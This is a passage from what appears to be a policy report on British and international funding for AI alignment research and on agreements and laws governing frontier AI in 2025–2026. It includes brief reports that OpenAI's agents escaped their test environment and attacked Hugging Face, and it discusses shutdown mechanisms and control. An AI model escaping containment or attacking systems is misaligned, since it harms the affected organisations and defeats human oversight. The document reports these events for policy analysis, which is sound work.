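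All three projects address the goals and reasoning of advanced systems, so they fit Ord's first research recommendation well. They also differ considerably from one another, and none depends on the others' success. But the funding may not last. Ministers announced the grants in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later closed applications and called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

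### How Safeguarded AI changed its purpose

Britain put more money into Safeguarded AI, a programme set up in 2024 to find out whether people could use powerful AI under mathematical guarantees. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds risky research with a large possible payoff. An AI system would propose, for example, a way to control a power grid. It would also have to supply a proof that, according to a mathematical model of the grid, the chance of harm stayed below an agreed limit. A simple checking program, the "gatekeeper", would allow the plan only if the proof was correct.

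Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. To show that a power grid returns to normal after a disturbance, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the grid a number, like its height above the bottom of a valley. If the controller always makes this number fall, the grid must move back towards its normal state at the bottom. Finding such a function for a complicated grid may be hopeless by hand, so an AI system searches for one. The engineers then need to trust only the small program that checks the result, not the AI.

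The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the grid and how well harm is defined. A proof can't protect against a storm that the modellers left out. The method is therefore promising for well-understood machinery, but much harder to apply to an AI system that talks to millions of people about anything they like.

By 2025, ARIA was paying nine British teams to apply the idea to safety-critical uses, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where such guarantees would be useful. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

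ARIA began to change course in late 2025. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI models into general tools for mathematical proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of applications such as grid control and supply chains. The original plan had considered it possible that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available. *Safeguarded AI* says that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally powerful model without one.

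The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. Some of this work could help contain AI agents, while most of it would make ordinary software harder for people or AI to attack. That is useful if AI becomes very good at hacking, and it arguably belongs under Ord's second research item. But ARIA has moved away from the part of the plan that would have restricted how people use advanced AI, and the current programme is not mainly alignment research.

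### Britain's plan of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending before his Budget. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate items and got £621 million, a total the government itself had not given:

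| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Detecting biological threats, faster vaccines and treatments |
| Surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Defence against disease |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems |
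| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British companies |
| Research and procurement contracts | £60 million | AI development |
| Regional mayors | £30 million | Local AI work |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Effects on the economy |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Skills |
| Prize for AI in public policy | £15 million | Public services, starting with healthcare |

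About two-thirds of the money, £415 million, is for security. The government also promised £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs. This may overlap with the AI Economics Institute, so leaving it out of the total is safer.

None of the eleven items is specifically for alignment. The most likely source of alignment funding is the £120 million for AISI, which has an alignment programme and makes grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money's purpose as "testing new AI systems and developing technical standards", along with research. It doesn't state how many years the money must last or how much is for alignment. The alignment share could be anything from nothing to most of the £120 million, though the emphasis on testing suggests it is nearer the lower end. Spread over three years, the £120 million would be £40 million a year,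 compared with AISI's earlier budget of about £66 million.

The two biosecurity items, which total £165 million, address engineered pandemics, a different danger on Ord's list. Ministers said the biosecurity laboratory had up to £300 million in backing, but only £100 million of that is public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. The government also wants philanthropists to contribute. The laboratory will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop medicines, which may save many lives but will not make AI systems better aligned.

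### From £543 million to about £21 million

Suppose someone adds up the headline figures from Britain's main announcements: £15 million for the launch of the Alignment Project, £27 million for its expansion, £59 million for Safeguarded AI, £22 million for its cybersecurity projects, £300 million for the biosecurity laboratory and £120 million for AISI. The sum is £543 million. Applying the counting rules reduces it like this:

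| Adjustment | Taken off | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | – | £543 million |
| Money counted twice (£15 million and £22 million) | £37 million | £506 million |
| Company credits and OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | £205.6 million | £300.4 million |
| Public money for the biosecurity laboratory | £100 million | £200.4 million |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | £141.4 million |
| AISI's new money, with no stated alignment share | £120 million | £21.4 million |

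The British government puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts it at $7.5 million. Both figures refer to the same grant, in different currencies.

The remaining £21 million still includes money from Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds, which also backed the Alignment Project, and the announcements do not list their shares separately. But it leaves out the salaries of AISI's own alignment researchers and, arguably, the early part of Safeguarded AI. Even allowing for these, Britain's identifiable grants for alignment come to tens of millions of pounds, a small part of the hundreds of millions that ministers have announced.

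That funding is enough to meet Ord's first research recommendation, which set no amount, but it would be harder to call it proportionate to the danger he described. If the Alignment Project's grants last two years on average, the £21 million comes to less than £11 million a year.

#### Comparing a budget with what companies invest

Now take a more generous imaginary budget of £100 million a year for alignment. Reuters gave an exchange rate in October 2026 of £0.7472 to the dollar, so the budget would be worth about $134 million. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that makes $740 billion:

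$134 million ÷ $740 billion = 0.00018, or about 0.02%.

The government would spend one dollar on alignment for about every $5,500 the four companies invest. Britain actually spends less than £11 million a year, or about 0.002% of the companies' investment.

This comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because most of the companies' money goes on data centres and equipment, which cost far more than researchers, and alignment research doesn't need to match that spending. Anthropic's operating expenses, which Reuters put at more than $12 billion in the previous year, are a fairer benchmark for an organisation that employs AI researchers, and £100 million would be about 1% of them. A comparison with other spending on alignment is more useful still, and by that measure the state's position has weakened quickly.

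### The $160 million for Resolution

The British-led fund's opening £15 million was large by the field's standards in 2025. It was worth more than the roughly $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor, had funded in 2024, a figure reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer is a news outlet that gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

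A year later, one private grant was far larger than it. In June 2026 members of AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to found a research organisation called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads it. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirmed the award. The first $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quoted Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

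At the October exchange rate, the whole grant is worth about £120 million, as much as the government's new money for AISI and more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The firmly committed part alone is three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution will pass a little of the money on to other researchers, so counting those grants separately in a total of private funding would count that money twice.

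Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's researchers want reasons to believe that its good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can spot the flaw in a bad answer. The researchers hope to prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training continues. They acknowledge in their launch statement that they do not aim to prove this for neural networks themselves, and that each of their approaches could fail. A proof that honesty is the winning strategy in a debate is also of little use if training in practice never reaches the point where honesty wins. They therefore plan to combine theory with experiments and to use AI for much of the routine work.

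FAR.AI, another non-profit that does technical safety research, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is close to the value of the entire Alignment Project, a government programme that has to support 60 teams.

### Whether governments should pay when others pay more

Much of the donors' money may soon come from the companies whose models the researchers study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Only part of this would go to AI safety. Stan notes that Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI called in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. She argues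 that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' share prices. A crash could then remove the researchers' funding, and a boom would enrich donors who may have reasons to protect the companies' value.

Tax revenue is less exposed to this problem, but a government fund is not automatically independent. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, justified the contribution on the reasonable grounds that independent teams should test "different assumptions and approaches". AISI's reviewers and board assessed the proposals, which offers some protection. But a company can still decline to contribute again, and the people running a fund that needs its money may hesitate to offend it.

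The independence of safety research also affects its results. AI companies have a commercial motive to make models do what customers want, but much less reason to pay for proof that their methods will fail or that they should stop. Irving and his colleagues stayed outside the companies partly because, if they find only obstacles, "we might need to yell". They also believe that most safety research inside companies has narrowed to a few mainly experimental approaches. They were raising money and recruiting when they wrote this, so they had an interest in making the gap in research look wide. These are reasons for independent funding, which a donor can provide as well as a state can.

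In some ways, a donor funds safety research better than a government does. Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation with Resolution to a confirmed grant in six weeks, while the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. Governments can sometimes move faster, and AISI's timetable for the Challenge Fund allows a decision in eight to ten weeks, though for at most £200,000. Governments are also tied to public-sector pay, while Resolution promises salaries well above those of universities and other non-profits and has already hired from AISI. More state funding might only make several employers compete for the same few people.

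Ministers can reasonably ask why taxpayers should subsidise AI companies. The British government argues that alignment research will increase trust in AI and help people adopt it, which would benefit the companies that sell it. This is an argument for making the companies pay while somebody else chooses the projects, perhaps through a compulsory levy instead of voluntary gifts. A levy would be a more dependable source of money, but a country with few large AI developers might find it hard to collect.

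Ord's argument that a government will underspend when most of the benefit goes to foreigners also applies to AI safety research. Governments could reduce this problem by funding research jointly, as Britain, Canada and Australia have begun to do. Donors who care about the whole world don't have this problem, which may help explain why they now give more.

The best use of public money may be to bring new people into the field. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce, that it may worsen the shortage, and that it doesn't plan to train people who still need much supervision, which is a job for universities. The Alignment Project brought economists and physicists to the subject, but it rejected 41 shortlisted proposals. At the average grant, funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million, or 15% of the new money for AISI, though some were probably not good enough. Doctoral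 students also need support for several years, and the lack of a second round and ARIA's change of direction give them little reason to count on it.

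## International agreements and binding rules on advanced AI

One country can test models and fund alignment research by itself, but it can't make developers elsewhere use the results. Ord's recommendations on international collaboration and governance bear on this problem, but a single conference would satisfy either, and governments have held many since 2023. It is more useful to ask how hard a government or company would find it to go back on what it agreed. From weakest to strongest, a commitment can take these forms:

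- talk, where the parties state a concern or an aim, but nobody could later show that they had broken their word;
- shared evidence, where they support a common account of the facts;
- a voluntary promise, where a named party undertakes to do something specific;
- a verified promise, where an outsider with enough access checks whether that party did it;
- a binding duty, where a law requires the action and somebody can punish a failure.

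This scale measures how firm a commitment is, not how much good it does. A law that companies can satisfy by publishing vague documents may protect people less than one company's voluntary decision to withhold a dangerous model.

### The summits after Bletchley

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI. The Bletchley summit dealt with more extreme dangers. Safety was less prominent at each of the three summits that followed.

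| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who did not | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation, inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China | United States, Britain | Access, sustainability, investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | No leading AI power stayed out | Development and wider use of AI |

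Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and kept close to the Bletchley agenda. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit. If governments had agreed on thresholds, they could then have discussed what a developer must do when a model crosses one. Chinese officials came to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

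France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it largely to promote investment and public-interest uses of AI. Governments did not agree on any thresholds there. The final statement treated safety as one of several priorities, alongside access, jobs and AI's energy use. The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

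India's AI Impact Summit had "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still sign the summit's declaration, because the declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Several companies pledged to share data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages.

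People worried about existential risk had reason to regret the change of theme, but many of the new signatories had sensible priorities. A government whose citizens can't see a doctor may care more about getting useful AI than about restraining models it will never build. Such governments also have safety concerns. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, a problem that testers working only in English would miss.

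### What the companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, the companies went further than the governments. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, set thresholds for severe risks, test its models against them, and explain which safeguards it would add as a model approached a threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, which no company had promised at Bletchley.

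Each company, however, chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and can change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Both changes fit Ord's argument that one laboratory's caution can't last long under competition.

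Outsiders can check whether a company has a framework more easily than whether the company follows it. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the commitments did not provide for anyone to settle the dispute.

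AI companies sometimes show voluntary restraint. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI had recently disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and faced public pressure, so the halt is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments themselves restrain anyone.

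### Who supplies the shared evidence

The Bletchley summit's most durable product is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and a second in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide the final text, which contains no policy recommendations.

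Sunak had taken inspiration from the climate panel, but it works differently from Bengio's team. Governments approve the summaries of the panel's reports line by line, which takes years and makes the findings hard for them to disown afterwards. Bengio's team can work much faster and has issued shorter updates between editions, which suits a subject that changes every few months. However, governments have less of a stake in its conclusions. The United States backed the first full report but not the second.

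At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to connect their safety institutes. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries (Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya) launched the network in San Francisco. China did not join. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model, often in different languages, and compare their results. Small differences in how testers phrase a task or let a model use tools can change its score, so without these comparisons two countries might disagree about a model's danger only because they tested it differently.

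In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done. Membership does not give an institute the right to see anyone's models. In September 2026 one member obstructed another when the White House asked American companies to withhold models from AISI.

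The UN has built a parallel system that is open to every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence without telling governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. According to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), the panel has addressed the most serious dangers, calling the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment an early warning of one route to losing human control.

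The Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is a regular meeting where governments discuss such findings but make no binding decisions. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. In November, he told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

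Bengio's report and the UN panel overlap a good deal. Two assessments may confuse ministers if they differ, and the same small group of experts must find time for both. But governments outside the summits' inner circle are more likely to trust a body that the whole General Assembly appointed, and either effort can continue if the other loses its funding or sponsors.

### From September to November 2026

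After the Hugging Face attack, leaders talked about AI safety more than at any time since Bletchley. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). McKee notes that the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that month that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, a predicament Ord had predicted. Guterres similarly objected to leaving the problem to the companies, saying in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve it.

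On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal led by Norway and Finland. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain ability thresholds.

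This is very close to Ord's proposal to explore new international institutions, and just as loosely worded. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France, where companies build most of the leading models or have major laboratories.

The US government preferred to deal with American companies. On 29 September Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies promised to put in place "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor check whether these work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. He called the promises "morally binding", and CBS News reported them under the headline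 *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

The accord could become stronger than the Seoul commitments because outside auditors check whether the companies keep their promises. But each company hires its own auditor, whose report goes to the company's board, and outsiders may never see it. The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had already promised to take them.

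A week earlier, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could be very important if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Trump played down any wider cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

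#### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

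The declaration stayed open, and the list soon changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Japan's Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The signatories committed to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and sharing information about serious incidents. They named misalignment and loss of control among the dangers, more plainly than at Bletchley. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use fills a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging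 Face did so during a test rather than in a product on sale.

The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could meet that commitment without changing its practices. McKee proposes that a promise of control is checkable only if it includes a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The Paris Call includes a promised stop, but no names, deadlines or numbers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

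Governments published different versions of the text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version omits the word from the same sentence. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft, but verification is the part of any such agreement that governments find hardest to accept.

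Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both agreements, and the leading Chinese developers had signed neither. The United States also showed that it would make international agreements on AI when they protected its lead. Within a week of the Paris meeting, its officials signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and five other countries. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. Unlike the Paris Call, which is about how anyone may develop the technology, it deals with who may have it.

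#### Guterres's deadline

Guterres made his own call for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk on 23 November, at the end of a special AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) both report that he urged countries to develop it within a year. His formal call asked them only to "begin discussions", which is far easier to do in that time. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing countries to act.

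The Bridgetown summit's call to action was mostly for investment, so that poorer countries could build and test AI themselves. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, went further, agreeing when asked that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She argued that the switch should be a condition of sale.

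The next day Guterres told the Security Council that only humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on much the same point in November 2024. *Future Proof* called for an international agreement on AI in nuclear command. Biden and Xi's understanding partly meets that request but, like the British pledge of 2022, does not cover warning systems.

### What a G20 compact would have to verify

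After receiving AISI's November letter about the limits of current safety techniques, Andy Burnham said he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a compact based on human control, transparency, independent verification of how companies develop AI, and making the most of AI's benefits. He asked nations to rally behind one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", Woollacott reported. The leaders meet in November 2027, about when Guterres's year runs out. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported.

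The G20 suits his purpose because the United States and China both belong to it, and in 2019 its leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. But it works by consensus, so either country can block whatever it dislikes, and its communiqués have no legal force. Members could quickly agree on human control and wide benefit, since those words oblige nobody to change anything, but agreeing on verification would be much harder.

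Members could agree that no company would let AI develop its successor without human approval at set stages. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in large data centres, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, compare training records with power use, and test the finished model. They would find it much harder to tell whether people had really approved each stage, or whether chips that seemed to be serving customers were running automated research. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on the development and deployment of frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Even if this is technically possible, the United States and China would each have to open some of their most valuable sites to foreign inspectors.

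Trump's remark about leading shows why international agreements are politically difficult. A country that expects to win a race has little desire to let inspectors slow it down. The argument against him is that a lead does not protect a country from its own accidents. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company with no Chinese rival involved.

### Duties that developers cannot decline

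The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, summarise their training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

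The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

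Most large developers follow a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. It requires them to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, whereas the Paris Call places no obligations on companies that refuse to sign it. The main gap is that the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the European market, so a company that keeps its strongest model for internal research may largely escape them.

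California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but each developer writes its own, so the state mostly enforces commitments that developers chose themselves. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers.

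New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules that conflict with his policy.

The penalties differ enormously. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California can impose up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be:

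$20 billion × 0.03 = $600 million, or 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble such a company, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

Britain has no comparable statute. The government elected in 2024 had promised rules for the most powerful models but had not delivered them by July 2025, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In November 2026 a Commons committee was still listing the missing powers. Ritchie and colleagues, including Markus Anderljung, who had worked on *Future Proof*, propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced development according to broad principles. They acknowledge that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape the market.

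One AI treaty exists, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it at once. It binds only states that ratify it, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security. Governments can choose how to apply it to private companies. It contains no thresholds or tests for frontier models, so it does little about the dangers that concerned Ord.

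### How firm the commitments are

| Commitment | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) summit statements | Talk | No specific action to check |
| September 2026 call for control | Talk | Signatories mostly ask others to act |
| UN Global Dialogue | Talk | A forum without binding decisions |
| Guterres's framework and Burnham's compact | Talk | Nobody has agreed to either yet |
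| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Shared evidence | They assess research and leave policy to governments |
| Network of institutes | Shared evidence | Common methods, but no right of access |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Voluntary promise | Companies judge themselves |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promise | Some specific steps, heavily qualified |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Auditors report to the companies' own boards |
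| California's law | Binding duty | Fines, but companies write their own frameworks |
| New York's law | Binding duty from January 2027 | Fines and faster reporting |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Binding duty | Large fines and power to withdraw a model |

Some of these grades are debatable. Much of the Paris Call is only talk, and the White House accord would move up a grade if the auditors published their findings. No item qualifies as a verified promise. AISI's testing comes closest, but AISI can't tell whether a company has withheld something. The empty middle grade matters because states that distrust each other will rarely accept a binding duty before somebody has shown that inspection works.

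Twenty-seven countries have accepted common, enforceable rules on frontier AI through the EU's AI Act. The Act is easy to overlook as an international agreement because people tend to count the EU as a single party. Its members could agree to these rules because they already shared a legislature and a court, institutions that the United States and China are very unlikely ever to share.

### Whether soft agreements lead to law

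McKee offers historical evidence that soft agreements prepare the way for binding ones. He examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. In his account, contracts, independent bodies and laws come later, so a company that publishes how it decides whether to stop would be taking a first step toward them. Because his sample includes only mechanisms that came to exist, it can't show how many promising first steps led nowhere.

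Recent AI laws repeat parts of earlier non-binding agreements. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and one of the recitals explaining the Act's purpose repeats the Bletchley Declaration's words about control and alignment. The safety frameworks that California requires resemble those that companies promised in Seoul. Developers who already publish a framework have less reason to fight a law requiring one, and Anthropic endorsed the California bill. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

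These cases are less conclusive than they look, because soft agreements seem to have influenced what lawmakers wrote more than whether they legislated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, so the summit supplied some of the Act's language but did not prompt the decision to legislate. California's law made existing practice compulsory and required little more.

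Others believe that voluntary promises take the place of law, because they let politicians say they have acted. On the day Trump signed the accord, he promised that the government would not limit AI development and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but it sets no date.

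In Britain, Sunak said in 2023 that the government should learn before it legislated. Three years later, AISI had learned a great deal, but Parliament had passed no law on advanced AI. The risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul were due at the 2025 Paris summit, but the Paris Call of 2026 still contained no shared limits on risk.

Whether a promise becomes law seems to depend mainly on whether those in power are willing to legislate. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento wanted rules and could use the voluntary texts as drafts, while ministers and presidents in London and Washington who were reluctant to regulate could cite the same texts as a reason to wait. Countries therefore need not wait for the United States and China to agree. Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a market, which would turn the promises into law wherever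 a government adopted the idea. Barbados could hardly impose such terms alone, because a developer would lose little by leaving. The EU market is too large for most developers to abandon, and smaller countries would be harder to ignore if they adopted the same conditions together.

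## Longtermist people, money and arguments in government AI policy

When governments began to act on advanced AI, they already employed some of the people who had urged them to do so. Longtermist donors were also funding think tanks, university research and fellowships in Congress. In 2023, critics in London and Washington argued that a small movement had gained too much power over AI policy. Their evidence was mostly about who had held which jobs and who had funded whom, which does not show why a government acted. Researchers can accept a donor's money without sharing the donor's ethics, and ministers can hire longtermists without sharing their concern for the distant future.

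### The authors of *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* has eleven authors, according to the publication list on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jess Whittlestone* page. Five of them, including Ord, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the report came out in June 2021.

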